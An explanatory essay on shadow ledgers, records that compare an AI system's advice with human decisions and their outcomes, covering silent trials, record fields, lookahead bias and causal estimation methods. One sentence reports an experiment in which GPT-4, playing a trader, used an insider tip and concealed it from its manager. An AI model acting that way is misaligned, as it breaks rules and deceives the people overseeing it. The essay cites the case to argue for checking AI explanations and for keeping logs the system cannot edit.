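# Shadow ledgers: recording what an AI system's advice would have produced

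## What a shadow ledger is and the question it has to answer

A shadow ledger is a dated record of what an AI system advised, what people decided and what happened next, with an estimate of what following the advice would have produced. A hospital might keep one for software that recommends drugs, or a lender for software that screens loan applications. In both cases a person still makes the decision. The ledger is a way to find out whether the advice deserves more weight or less before anyone changes who decides.

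"Shadow ledger" is not an established term. MarTech's *Why AI agent adoption is creating unseen risk across the enterprise* uses it instead for the hidden risks that build up when companies deploy AI agents. Anyone who wants to keep a ledger in the sense used here has to piece the method together from silent trials in medicine (the AI runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its output), paper portfolios in finance (records of trades that nobody placed), logs of rejected advice, and the statistics of cause and effect. Silent trials alone go by at least four names, listed in *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running them.

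Suppose a hospital's ledger records the following case. A 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form and so raises the risk of stroke. The system recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely. The doctor has seen the man struggle to cross the room, worries that he will fall and bleed, and decides not to prescribe it. Seven months later, the man has a stroke.

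| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Start an anticoagulant |
| Decision | No anticoagulant |
| Result at 12 months without the drug | Stroke in month 7 |
| Result at 12 months with the drug | ? |

We can't count this as a win for the system, because anticoagulants do not prevent every stroke. On the drug, the man might have had the same stroke, or he might have fallen in month two and bled into his brain. We would need the last row to know whether the drug would have helped him, but follow-up can't fill it in, because he lived only through the year without the drug.

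Rejected recommendations of this kind are common. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication-related alerts, depending on the study. The paper treats each override as useful information about what an expert prefers, which seems right, but a log of overrides still doesn't record what would have happened if the clinician had followed the alert.

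### Potential outcomes and selective labels

Let A be the advice, D the decision and Y the outcome that followed, with Y = 1 for a good result (here, twelve months without a stroke or a major bleed) and Y = 0 for a bad one. A potential outcome, Y(d), is the outcome a case would have had under decision d, whether or not that decision was made. The man has two potential outcomes, Y(drug) and Y(no drug), but the ledger records only one of them.

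*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by their outcomes with and without an intervention. The paper studies bail, where the intervention is requiring cash before release and the bad outcome is a new crime, but the same categories apply here. "Safe" cases turn out well under either decision, and "risky" ones turn out badly under either. A "preventable" case goes badly only without the intervention, and a "backlash" case goes badly only with it. The case of the man with the stroke was either preventable or risky. The entry looks the same whether the doctor's refusal led to his stroke or he would have had it anyway.

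In a disagreement case, the decision differed from the advice, so A ≠ D. The disagreement is also an override if the person who decided had seen the advice, so a silent trial can have disagreements but no overrides. Y(A) is the recorded outcome when the advice and decision match, but its row is empty when they differ.

Statisticians use the term selective labels for the general problem that people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in small-scale lending. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no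 repayment record. In lending, the problem arises only in the second case, because the lender knows in advance what a refused loan returns. The drug case is worse because both treating and not treating have uncertain results, so every disagreement leaves an outcome unknown.

The hospital could fill the blank by looking at patients who did take the drug, but only if they are similar to this man. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that missing outcomes become harder to deal with when the person deciding sees things that the record leaves out. Here, the doctor saw the man walk. If the record has no field for gait, the patients on the drug will tend to be the steadier ones, and their results will make the advice look better than it is.

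### Accuracy, help and replacement

People reading a ledger tend to mix up three questions: whether the advice was accurate, whether giving it helped people decide, and whether carrying it out would have been better than what people did.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of deciding. Under human-alone, a person decides without advice. Under human-with-AI, a person receives the advice and then decides. Under AI-alone, someone carries out the advice unchanged. Whether the advice helps depends on how human-with-AI compares with human-alone. Whether it should replace people's decisions depends on how AI-alone compares with the organisation's current arrangement. Accuracy is a separate question, answered by checking the system's output against the facts.

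Even accuracy has to be interpreted carefully, because much software of this kind predicts an outcome but recommends an action. Imai and colleagues note that a typical risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is if nobody intervenes. Such a score could get the stroke risk of untreated patients exactly right and still lead to bad recommendations, if the drug would cause bleeding in the same patients who were at high risk of stroke.

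Accurate advice can also fail to help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Working alone from the full text, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, though they chose the best course of action in only 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that mostly relied on internet search or what they already knew. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and a newer one might ask better questions. But even when a relevant condition came up, as it did in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, many participants left it out of their answer. A record of how well the models named conditions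 on their own would have made them look like nearly perfect advisers.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) observe in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's judgment only when it contradicts that judgment. A less accurate model may therefore be the better adviser if it is strong where the expert is weak.

An AI's advice can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the AI's own. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same chest X-rays or suspected melanomas with and without AI support. In all six settings, which covered 8,723 readings in total, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise; in one chest X-ray setting, the gain over unaided clinicians was smaller than its standard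 error. Still, a hospital that checked only whether the AI helped its clinicians would have concluded that it did, and missed that the model scored higher alone.

That ordering is common but not universal. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combinations did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the human and the AI. The experiments differ so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. On a coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a bail trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County,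 Wisconsin. Showing the judge a risk tool's recommendations did not significantly improve decisions, while following the tool alone would have meant requiring cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The bail data are interim, but they are enough to show that neither answer can be used in place of the other.

In the clinical reading studies, researchers could score all three ways of deciding on the same case, because whether a mole is malignant doesn't depend on what the clinician says. Most ledgers lack this advantage. Khosravi and Huo point out that once an organisation puts a human-AI workflow into use, it sees only that workflow's results. It can sometimes recover a missing comparison by repeating the task, as when an engineer redoes a piece of code without the agent, but it can't repeat a year of a patient's life.

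An ordinary ledger, in which every decision-maker sees every piece of advice, cannot show whether the advice helped, because it contains no cases that a human decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising which cases come with advice is enough to estimate the difference the advice makes. The same trial gives only bounds on how the AI would perform alone, meaning the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

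### Why only the disagreements count

A shadow ledger is meant to answer whether carrying out the AI system's advice would have been better, and a little algebra shows which entries are relevant to that question.

Let the value of a way of deciding be its average outcome. The decisions people actually made have value E[Y(D)], and AI-alone has value E[Y(A)], where E means the average over all cases. The second value minus the first is the average of Y(A) − Y(D).

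Now let 1{A≠D} be a marker that equals 1 when advice and decision differ and 0 when they match. In a case where they match, Y(A) and Y(D) are the same number, so the case contributes zero. Multiplying by the marker therefore changes nothing:

E[Y(A)] − E[Y(D)] = E[(Y(A) − Y(D)) × 1{A≠D}]

The right-hand side also equals the share of cases where the system and the doctors disagree, multiplied by the average gain or loss from the advice in those cases. A system that almost always agrees with the doctors therefore cannot do much better or worse than they do.

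The share varies widely. In Dane County, the judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases. In a Utah trial of the same tool, preliminary counts from Imai and colleagues work out to 58% disagreement when judges had not seen the recommendation and 52% when they had. In Dane County, agreement was also about 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge could see the advice. What D stands for therefore depends on whether people see the advice. In a silent trial, the equation compares AI-alone with human-alone. When people see the advice, it compares AI-alone with human-with-AI, and some of the agreements exist only because the advice changed someone's mind.

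The equation assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on how anyone reached it. If the doctor tells a patient that the computer also recommended the drug, and the patient then takes the pills more reliably, the same prescription has two different outcomes and agreement cases no longer cancel. The equation also assumes that a decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a decision to test one patient that changes whether another falls ill. Intensive care poses the same problem, because advice that would have been good for each patient separately may be impossible to follow for all of them when beds run out.

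### A thousand invented cases

Suppose a hospital's shadow ledger holds 1,000 cases. The AI's advice matched the human's decision in 800 of them. In the other 200, the human's decision turned out well 140 times and badly 60 times. How would the hospital have done if it had always followed the AI's advice?

| Cases | Number | Change in good outcomes under AI-alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and decision agree | 800 | 0 |
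| They differ, and the human's choice turned out well | 140 | −140 to 0 |
| They differ, and the human's choice turned out badly | 60 | 0 to +60 |
| All | 1,000 | −140 to +60 |

The advice could have improved only on the human choices that went badly, and could have done worse only than those that went well. It could have succeeded in anywhere from 0 to all 200 of the disagreements, so following it every time would have changed the success rate by between −14 and +6 percentage points. To do better than the human choices, it would have had to succeed in more than 140 of the 200, or 70%.

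The range leans towards the human, but we can't tell how often the system's advice would have worked from the fact that the doctors were right in 70% of their disagreements with it. When the two recommend different treatments, both may work, or neither. If the cases were yes-or-no diagnoses, exactly one of two conflicting answers would be correct. The system would then have been right in the other 30% of disagreements, or 60 times, and following it would have lowered the success rate by exactly 8 points.

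The hospital still needs the 800 agreements to work out its overall success rate and to find cases, possibly many, in which doctor and system were both wrong. But missing results among the agreements don't have to affect the comparison. Suppose the hospital lost track of 100 of the 800 patients. If an analyst worked out a range for each way of deciding and then subtracted one range from the other, they would count the 100 unknown results twice and report a difference of −24 to +16 points. Taking the difference case by case cancels out those results, and the range is again −14 to +6. Guerdan and colleagues prove a more general version of this for comparisons between human and algorithmic decisions. A hospital with limited money for follow-up should spend it on the disagreements.

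Recording more cases like these will not narrow the range, however. It is 20 points wide because 20% of the cases were disagreements, so 100,000 cases in the same proportions would still give −14 to +6. To narrow it, the hospital needs another source of information about the missing outcomes, or an assumption it is prepared to defend.

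## What to record, when, and who keeps the record

Some of the information that could narrow the hospital's range of −14 to +6 points is available only when the decision is made, so the ledger has to record it then. For example, nobody can look up two years later how the man with atrial fibrillation walked unless the doctor wrote it down that day.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the records of AI trading agents by asking whether someone who wasn't there could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The same test works for other ledgers. The paper looks for time-stamped inputs, the system's stated reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. No study in its survey recorded more than three of the five.

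### The fields of an entry

A completed entry for the 78-year-old might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Chart extract sent 3 March 2025, 10:09; exact copy stored; no information on gait |
| System | Model version 4.1.2, prompt version 12, guideline library of 1 February 2025 |
| Advice | Start an anticoagulant |
| Confidence | Chance of a stroke or major bleed within 12 months: 6% with the drug, 9% without |
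| Alternatives | Second choice: a procedure to seal off the pouch in the heart where most clots form |
| Doctor's own decision | No anticoagulant, recorded 10:12 |
| Advice shown | Yes, at 10:13 |
| Final decision | No anticoagulant, recorded 10:19 |
| Reason for override | Unsteady when crossing the room; might fall and bleed |
| Outcome measure | 12 months without a stroke or major bleed; research office to check hospital and death records on 3 March 2026 |
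| Outcome | Stroke on 28 September 2025 (Y = 0) |
| Outcome if the doctor had followed the advice | Unknown |

The input field should hold exactly what the system received, because small differences can ruin the advice. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On images held back from its original dataset, its AUC was 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.) On new patients the AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and many of the new ones had never been saved in that format. When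 the team converted them to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. A ledger that recorded only "kidney ultrasound" would have shown that the model had failed, but nobody could have used it to find out why.

The version field stops an analyst from averaging results from different systems. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that the advice may change without any change to the host software's code, because a vendor can release a new model, a developer can edit the prompt, or someone can update the documents the system searches. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, audited 15 language models and found that one of the main results shifted when the same model ran at a different numerical precision. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 131 studies of commercial eye-imaging software, and only 27% of them reported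 the model version.

The ledger should record the advice word for word, with the system's confidence and its ranking of the alternatives. Without the confidence, nobody can check whether recommendations made at 90% confidence turn out right nine times in ten. Ren and colleagues cite a test on prediction-market questions in which every model was overconfident. Without the ranking, a system that listed four treatments can get the credit for whichever one worked. The system's explanation is worth storing too, but only as a claim to check. Ren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a trader under pressure, used an insider tip in most runs and usually concealed this from its manager.

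The ledger also needs to record when the advice appeared. Otherwise, it will count advice that nobody read, or that came too late, as overridden. Some sepsis alerts, for example, appear after doctors have already acted. If doctors record their own decisions before the advice appears, the ledger also shows which agreements the advice produced and which would have happened anyway.

The best source for the final decision is usually whoever carried it out. A doctor can click "accept" and then prescribe something else. Ren and colleagues use an invented trading example in which the agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

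Doctors must record their reason for an override before anyone knows the outcome, because a doctor may remember the decision differently after the patient has a stroke. The hospital can also use these reasons to find out which fields its records lack. If doctors repeatedly give "unsteady" as a reason, the hospital should start recording gait for every patient, including those whose doctors follow the advice. Otherwise, an analyst will know which untreated patients were unsteady but not which patients who took the drug were.

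The entry should state from the start which outcome will be measured and on what date, because someone who chose the date afterwards could make either side look right. Six months after the decision the man was well, and the refusal looked sensible, but a month later he had a stroke. The hospital should also decide in advance how to count awkward results, such as a death from some other cause. The last row stays empty until an analyst estimates it, and the analyst should record the date and method with the estimate so that nobody later mistakes it for an observation.

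### Running the system silently

The sample entry came from a system that showed its advice to the doctor. A hospital that is not ready for that can run the system on live cases and hide the output.

*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for keeping a shadow ledger in pathology. The researchers have used it at three institutions for a model that predicts, from an ordinary stained slide of a lung tumour, whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The mutation determines which drug a patient should get first. The researchers freeze the model and register the trial with the model's name and version. STEP then searches the laboratory's systems for new cases on a schedule. For each slide, it computes a fingerprint from the slide's identifier and location and the model's name and version. If the trial already has a job with that fingerprint, STEP skips the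 slide, so overlapping searches don't enter the same case twice. Otherwise it assigns a run number, submits the slide to the model and stores the score. Information that arrives later, such as a laboratory result, can be attached under the same run number.

STEP also records runs that fail. Without them, the ledger would contain only the cases that the system could handle. The fingerprint identifies the slide and the file's location, but it doesn't depend on the contents of the image. If someone overwrote the file with a differently processed version, the fingerprint would stay the same, and a problem like the one with the kidney images could go unnoticed. A ledger should fingerprint the file's contents as well.

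The STEP paper is about whether the software works, so it doesn't report the model's accuracy, but an earlier silent trial does. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used older cases to choose cut-off scores, then ran the model on 197 new samples at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center over four months. Its AUC was 0.890 when compared with genomic sequencing results. With the loosest cut-offs, the model could have made 43% of rapid genetic tests unnecessary, matching the estimate from the older cases. With the strictest, the figure was 18%, below the earlier estimate of 25%. Replaying old slides could also have produced an AUC, but it couldn't have shown that the model's result would arrive in time. In the trial, the result was available a median of 44 minutes after the molecular laboratory logged the sample, compared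 with about 49 hours for the rapid test.

As in the studies of X-rays and moles, the researchers could score every piece of advice, because sequencing reveals the mutation whatever the doctors decide. They did not learn whether patients would live longer if the predictions guided treatment, and they call for a trial to find out.

Silent trials in medicine have mostly measured only accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) started from 891 articles and found 75 silent evaluations, from 16 countries according to the STEP paper. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUC and the share of positive predictions that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the same patients, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little on how people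 would use the tools or on consulting those affected. Lana Tikhomirov, its corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

To start a shadow ledger from a silent trial, a hospital would need to store each clinician's decision next to the hidden advice. The usual silent trial might not include this record, because an AUC doesn't compare advice with decisions.

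Project CANAIRI, an international consortium on trials of medical AI led by McCradden, is writing guidance for silent trials. McCradden and colleagues want the trials to cover much more than accuracy, including data security, the choice of risk thresholds, fairness among local patients, and whether the tool fits into daily work. McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool.

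Running the system silently gives the cleanest comparison between the AI alone and people alone, because the advice can't influence anyone. For the same reason, it can't show whether people would follow the advice or use it well. A trial can provide some evidence on both questions by showing the advice to one group and running the system silently in the comparison group, as Penda Health did in its clinics in Kenya.

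### Asking the person first

The doctor in the sample entry recorded a decision at 10:12 and saw the advice at 10:13. With this order, the ledger has a human decision from before the advice and another from after it for the same patient, so it shows how often advice changes a decision and in which direction. If the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a tumour has a mutation, the ledger also shows whether the changes were improvements.

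When the outcome depends on the treatment, a doctor who first decides against an anticoagulant and then prescribes it still won't know how the patient would have done without it.

The first answer may also be an unreliable baseline. A doctor who knows that advice is coming may think less hard before answering, or may stick to the first answer afterwards to avoid looking inconsistent. People also sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. To measure how often this happens, the hospital could withhold the advice in a random sample of cases and still ask for a second decision. If doctors revised 5% of their decisions without advice and 12% with it, the advice would account for about 7 percentage points. None of this is practical in an emergency, and elsewhere it takes time that busy staff may not give for long.

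### Replaying old cases

The quickest way to fill a ledger is to run a system on old cases. The outcomes are already known, and an analyst can try several versions of the system on the same patients. But the old records may contain information that nobody had when the doctor made the decision, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk added at discharge. They also can't show how the doctor would have responded to the advice.

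Language models bring a more serious problem, because their training data may include the outcomes. A model trained in 2024 has probably processed many articles on why Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. If an analyst asks it to trade as though it were January 2023, a recommendation to buy Nvidia could come from good analysis or from those articles, and the profit would be the same either way.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and let them trade NASDAQ-100 shares in two half-years. One was the middle of 2021, inside the training period, and the other was the second half of 2024, after it. The market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.79% and 13.35%.

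All five agents did much worse in 2024 than in 2021. Their total returns were 50% to 72% lower, and their Sharpe ratios (return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns) were 51% to 62% lower.

Two half-years are a small sample, and they may have differed in ways that the overall market return doesn't capture. The paper's other experiments make memory a more convincing explanation. When the researchers altered the inputs, for instance by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones, between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. They also asked three language models 2,000 questions about past prices and events, and average scores ranged from 85% to 93% depending on the type of question.

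The paper goes too far when it calls what remained "a statistical zero". A positive return that falls by 72% is still positive, and the paper reports no test of whether the remaining returns could be due to chance. In its later comparison, covering July 2024 to June 2025, one of the five agents made 27.79% trading Apple shares while the shares lost 3.36%. I read the main result as a warning that replay can double an adviser's apparent performance or inflate it even more.

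In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes a strategy from a group of students in a finance course at the University of Texas. It predicted Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed on dates just past the model's training cutoff.

This can happen even when a model doesn't recall a particular price. Jia gave language models monthly economic data and asked for market forecasts, with and without the date. Adding the date to the same data made the forecasts gloomier for crisis months than for calm ones. When Jia put a false date on the data, the gloom depended on the false date. All six of the 2026-generation models showed both effects.

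Telling a model to ignore what came later doesn't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which such instructions failed to stop the recall and models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) try to subtract what a model remembers while it is running. Their method cut one model's average return on past data by 67.1% and hardly changed the three larger models' results on 2025 data, as one would hope if it removed memory and left skill alone. However, they tested it on only five large companies and fairly small models.

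The simplest protection is to replay only cases from after the training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that one Llama model's recall of outcomes dropped to about zero in the year after its cutoff. Jia found that models' usable knowledge ended as much as eight months before the date the vendor stated, so vendors' dates are only a rough guide. However, a new model has few such cases, and every new version needs a fresh set.

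The danger is milder for a hospital. A language model is unlikely to have trained on this man's chart, but it may well have trained on drug trials and guidelines published after his appointment. Its advice on his case could then be better than any adviser could have given at the time.

Rerunning a model cannot reliably recover advice that nobody saved. Ren and colleagues report that, in their experiment, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Some smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable, but only 20% to 42% accurate.

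### Fixed dates and an independent keeper

Even a complete ledger is of little use if someone can change it after the outcomes are known. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a widely used database of stock analysts' recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. The entries for past years should have been identical in every copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of them changed from one download to the next.

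| Change to past entries | 2003 to 2004 downloads | All successive downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation altered | 2,411 | 15,828 |
| Entry deleted | 3,965 | 131,413 |
| Entry added | 33,335 | 74,214 |
| Analyst's name removed | 18,059 | 23,838 |
| Total | 57,770 | 245,293 |

The owner, Thomson Financial, attributed most of the changes to data-handling mistakes. Some brokers had also asked it to convert their old ratings to a new scale. Ljungqvist and colleagues don't allege fraud, but the changes weren't random. Recommendations far from the consensus, which matter most to an analyst's reputation, were more likely to change. The changes also affected how valuable the advice appeared. In the 2004 copy, shares gained an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected 2007 copy. Copies from 2001 to 2005 also made good stock-picking look more persistent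 than it was.

The researchers could find all this only because they had old copies that Thomson could not alter. A ledger can easily get the same protection from a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any character in the file changes. If the hospital sends each day's hash to an outside body, anyone can later check whether the entries are still the same. Jia used a hash this way to lock the audit plan before running it on any models beyond those used to develop it. Keeping the hash next to the file would achieve little, because someone who can edit the file can replace the hash too. Mistakes should be corrected in a new dated entry, with the original left in place.

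A hash proves that an entry hasn't changed since a certain time. It can't prove that the entry was true, or that nobody left out an embarrassing case before sending the file, so it matters who keeps the ledger. The vendor wants the advice to look good, and the department may want its own decisions to look good. In the sample entry, a research office reads the outcomes. That office should also receive the advice directly from the system as the system produces it. Consecutive case numbers would make missing entries visible. Such independence is far from standard, and only 38% of the eye-imaging studies were independent of the manufacturer. If the AI system can write to the ledger, the keeper also has to make sure that the system can't edit old entries. Ren and colleagues treat a log as the agent's own account if the agent can rewrite it, however detailed the log is.

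Existing law helps only in part. US broker-dealers must reportedly keep electronic records either on storage that nobody can overwrite or with a trail that can recreate anything altered or deleted, but the rule covers the firm's books and doesn't settle whether prompts and model outputs count. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the record of the anticoagulant advice before the man had his stroke.

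The keeper should also know about each ledger before its first case is recorded. Otherwise, a vendor could start ten ledgers, wait a year and publish only the best. Financial firms can do the same with portfolios that nobody bought, and regulators have rules on advertising hypothetical returns.

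## Estimating the result of advice that was not followed

The last row of a disagreement case is always empty, and no method can fill it in for a single patient. An analyst can only estimate how often the advice would have worked across many disagreements, and there are four methods for doing so. The methods that require the fewest assumptions give vague answers or need an experiment. The others use the existing records but rely on assumptions that may be false. In their basic form, all four treat each case as one decision with one outcome, so a treatment that a doctor revises every month needs a more elaborate method.

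### Bounds

The hospital's range of −14 to +6 points is a pair of bounds. The analyst calculated it by assuming only that each outcome is either good or bad, is recorded correctly in the ledger, and depends on nothing but the decision. The doctors' reasons for disagreeing don't affect the bounds. Bounds like these are rarely wrong, but they are often too wide to be useful. If a later trial put the gain well outside them, the hospital should suspect its outcome data or a change in its patients.

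Both ends of the range are also estimates. If the 1,000 cases are a sample of the patients the hospital will treat, allowing for sampling error widens the range to about −16 to +7.

An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption. Suppose the hospital concludes from earlier drug trials that the advice would have worked in at least half of the 200 disagreements. This raises the advice's minimum number of successes from 0 to 100, compared with the doctors' 140. The lower bound therefore rises from −14 to −4, while the upper bound stays at +6. The analyst should report both ranges so that readers who reject the assumption can use the wider one.

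### Random assignment

Suppose the hospital now runs a small trial on its next 1,000 cases, which again include 200 disagreements. Staff follow the system's advice in 40 of these, chosen at random, and the doctor's choice in the other 160.

| What staff carried out | Cases | Turned out well | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's advice | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| The doctor's choice | 160 | 112 | 70% |

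Because the 40 patients were chosen at random, they should resemble the other 160 even in unrecorded traits, such as gait. In cases of disagreement, following the advice had a success rate 10 percentage points higher than not following it. These make up a fifth of all cases, so following the advice every time would have raised the hospital's overall success rate by about 2 points.

That estimate is still rough. The 10-point gap has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 160), or 7.3 points, so the 95% interval among the disagreements is about −4 to +24 points. Disagreements are a fifth of all cases, so the interval for the whole hospital is about −1 to +5 points. The advice might still do slight harm, but a loss anywhere near 14 points looks very unlikely. Unlike the bounds, this interval narrows as cases accumulate. If the true gain among disagreements is 10 points, the hospital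 would have a four in five chance of detecting it with about 580 disagreements split evenly, or 2,900 cases in all.

Doctors will refuse to let chance decide some cases, often with good reason. They should do so before the draw, and the ledger should record each refusal. Suppose they exclude 50 of the 200 disagreements, and their own choices work in 35 of those. The trial provides no evidence on these 50, so the analyst can only bound the effect of following the advice in them, between 35 fewer good outcomes and 15 more. If the advice raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in the other 150 disagreements, the overall effect lies between −2 and +3 points, before allowing for sampling error.

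A trial like this usually fails because people get around the draw. The advice group may contain fewer frail patients than chance would explain, or more of its outcomes may be missing. Staff may also quietly give the doctor's choice to some patients who were drawn for the advice group. Dropping those patients from the analysis lets the doctors' judgment influence the comparison again, so analysts should keep every patient in the group they were drawn for.

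### Lenient and strict deciders

Many organisations can't randomise their decisions, but they often assign cases almost at random. A patient sees whichever doctor is on shift, and some doctors follow the system's advice more readily than others. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how economists use such differences among bail judges, patent examiners and doctors to estimate a decision's effect.

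Take only the patients for whom the system recommends an anticoagulant. One doctor follows the advice in 90% of these cases and a stricter colleague in 70%. Shifts divide the patients more or less at random. Suppose 80% of the first doctor's patients do well and 78% of the second's. If the doctors differ in nothing else that matters, the 2-point gap must come from the 20% of patients whose prescription depended on which doctor they saw. Among those patients, the drug raised the success rate by 2 ÷ 20, or 10 points. In general:

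effect of following the advice = (difference in success rates) ÷ (difference in how often the doctors follow it)

This method works only if the doctors see comparable patients and this one decision is the only reason their results differ. The second condition fails if the doctor who follows the advice more often also monitors blood pressure more closely. The method also assumes that the stricter doctor never prescribes the drug to a patient whom the other would refuse. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. In effect, it means that all the doctors rank patients in the same order and differ only in how far down the ranking they prescribe.

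The monotonicity condition is a lot to expect of people with different skills. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. They also describe evidence from panels of judges, who can be compared directly because they rule on the same cases. The judges often broke the condition, but not badly enough to bias the estimates much. The method also works under a weaker version of the condition, in which, for each patient, the doctors who would prescribe the drug are on average more lenient than those who wouldn't.

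Some violations of these conditions can be detected. Two doctors who follow the advice equally often should have equally good results, so a clear gap between them means that one of the conditions is false. The method can also be used to estimate the characteristics of patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw. An impossible estimate, such as −10% of them having diabetes, shows that something is wrong, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that this kind of test will probably catch only gross violations.

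When there are many doctors, measuring each doctor's leniency from all of that doctor's patients can bias the estimate towards a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients, which the method was supposed to avoid. This happens because the measure includes the treatment of the patient under study. Analysts correct it by leaving that patient out when they measure the doctor's leniency.

For someone keeping a ledger, the bigger limitation is that the estimate covers only patients whom the doctors would treat differently. In the example, even the doctor more willing to prescribe the drug refuses it to 10% of the patients for whom the system recommends it. AI-alone would give the drug to those patients too, and the method provides no evidence on what would happen to them.

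### Adjusting for recorded differences

The easiest approach is to use the ledger as it stands. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one way of making decisions to estimate how another would have performed. Here, an analyst uses the doctors' decisions to estimate the results the AI alone would have produced.

In the hospital's trial, one in five disagreements was randomly assigned to follow the advice, so each of those 40 cases counts as five. Their 32 good results become 160 out of 200. Each of the other 160 cases counts as 1.25, so the doctors' 112 good results become 140 out of 200. The advice therefore produces an estimated 20 more good outcomes in 1,000 cases, or 2 percentage points, as before.

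Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to decisions that nobody randomised. The analyst uses the records to estimate how likely the doctors were to do what the system advised in each case. Every case in which they did so gets a weight of one divided by that probability:

estimate of E[Y(A)] = (1/n) × Σ 1{D = A} × Y / p(X)

X is everything the ledger recorded before the final decision, including the advice, and p(X) is the probability that the decision matches the advice in a case with that record. The sum runs over all n cases. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, the system recommends the drug for all of them, and the doctors prescribe it to 25. Each of the 25 gets a weight of 4. If 20 of them do well, the estimate is that 80 of the 100 would have done well on the drug.

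A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, m(X), which predicts the chance of a good outcome if the doctor follows the advice:

estimate of E[Y(A)] = (1/n) × Σ [ m(X) + 1{D = A} × (Y − m(X)) / p(X) ]

Suppose a crude model predicts a 75% chance of success for each of the 100 patients. That implies 18.75 good results among the 25 who took the drug, but there were 20. Weighting the surplus of 1.25 by 4 adds 5 good results to the predicted 75, for a total of 80 again. In a large enough sample, the estimate is right if either model is right. If m(X) is correct, the errors Y − m(X) average out to zero whatever the weights are. If p(X) is correct, the weighted errors offset the mistakes in m(X), as they did here.

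*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) relies mainly on a doubly robust estimator to value a fixed decision rule. It also lists the known weaknesses of off-policy evaluation: high variance, unreliable confidence intervals, and conclusions that depend on which estimator the analyst picks.

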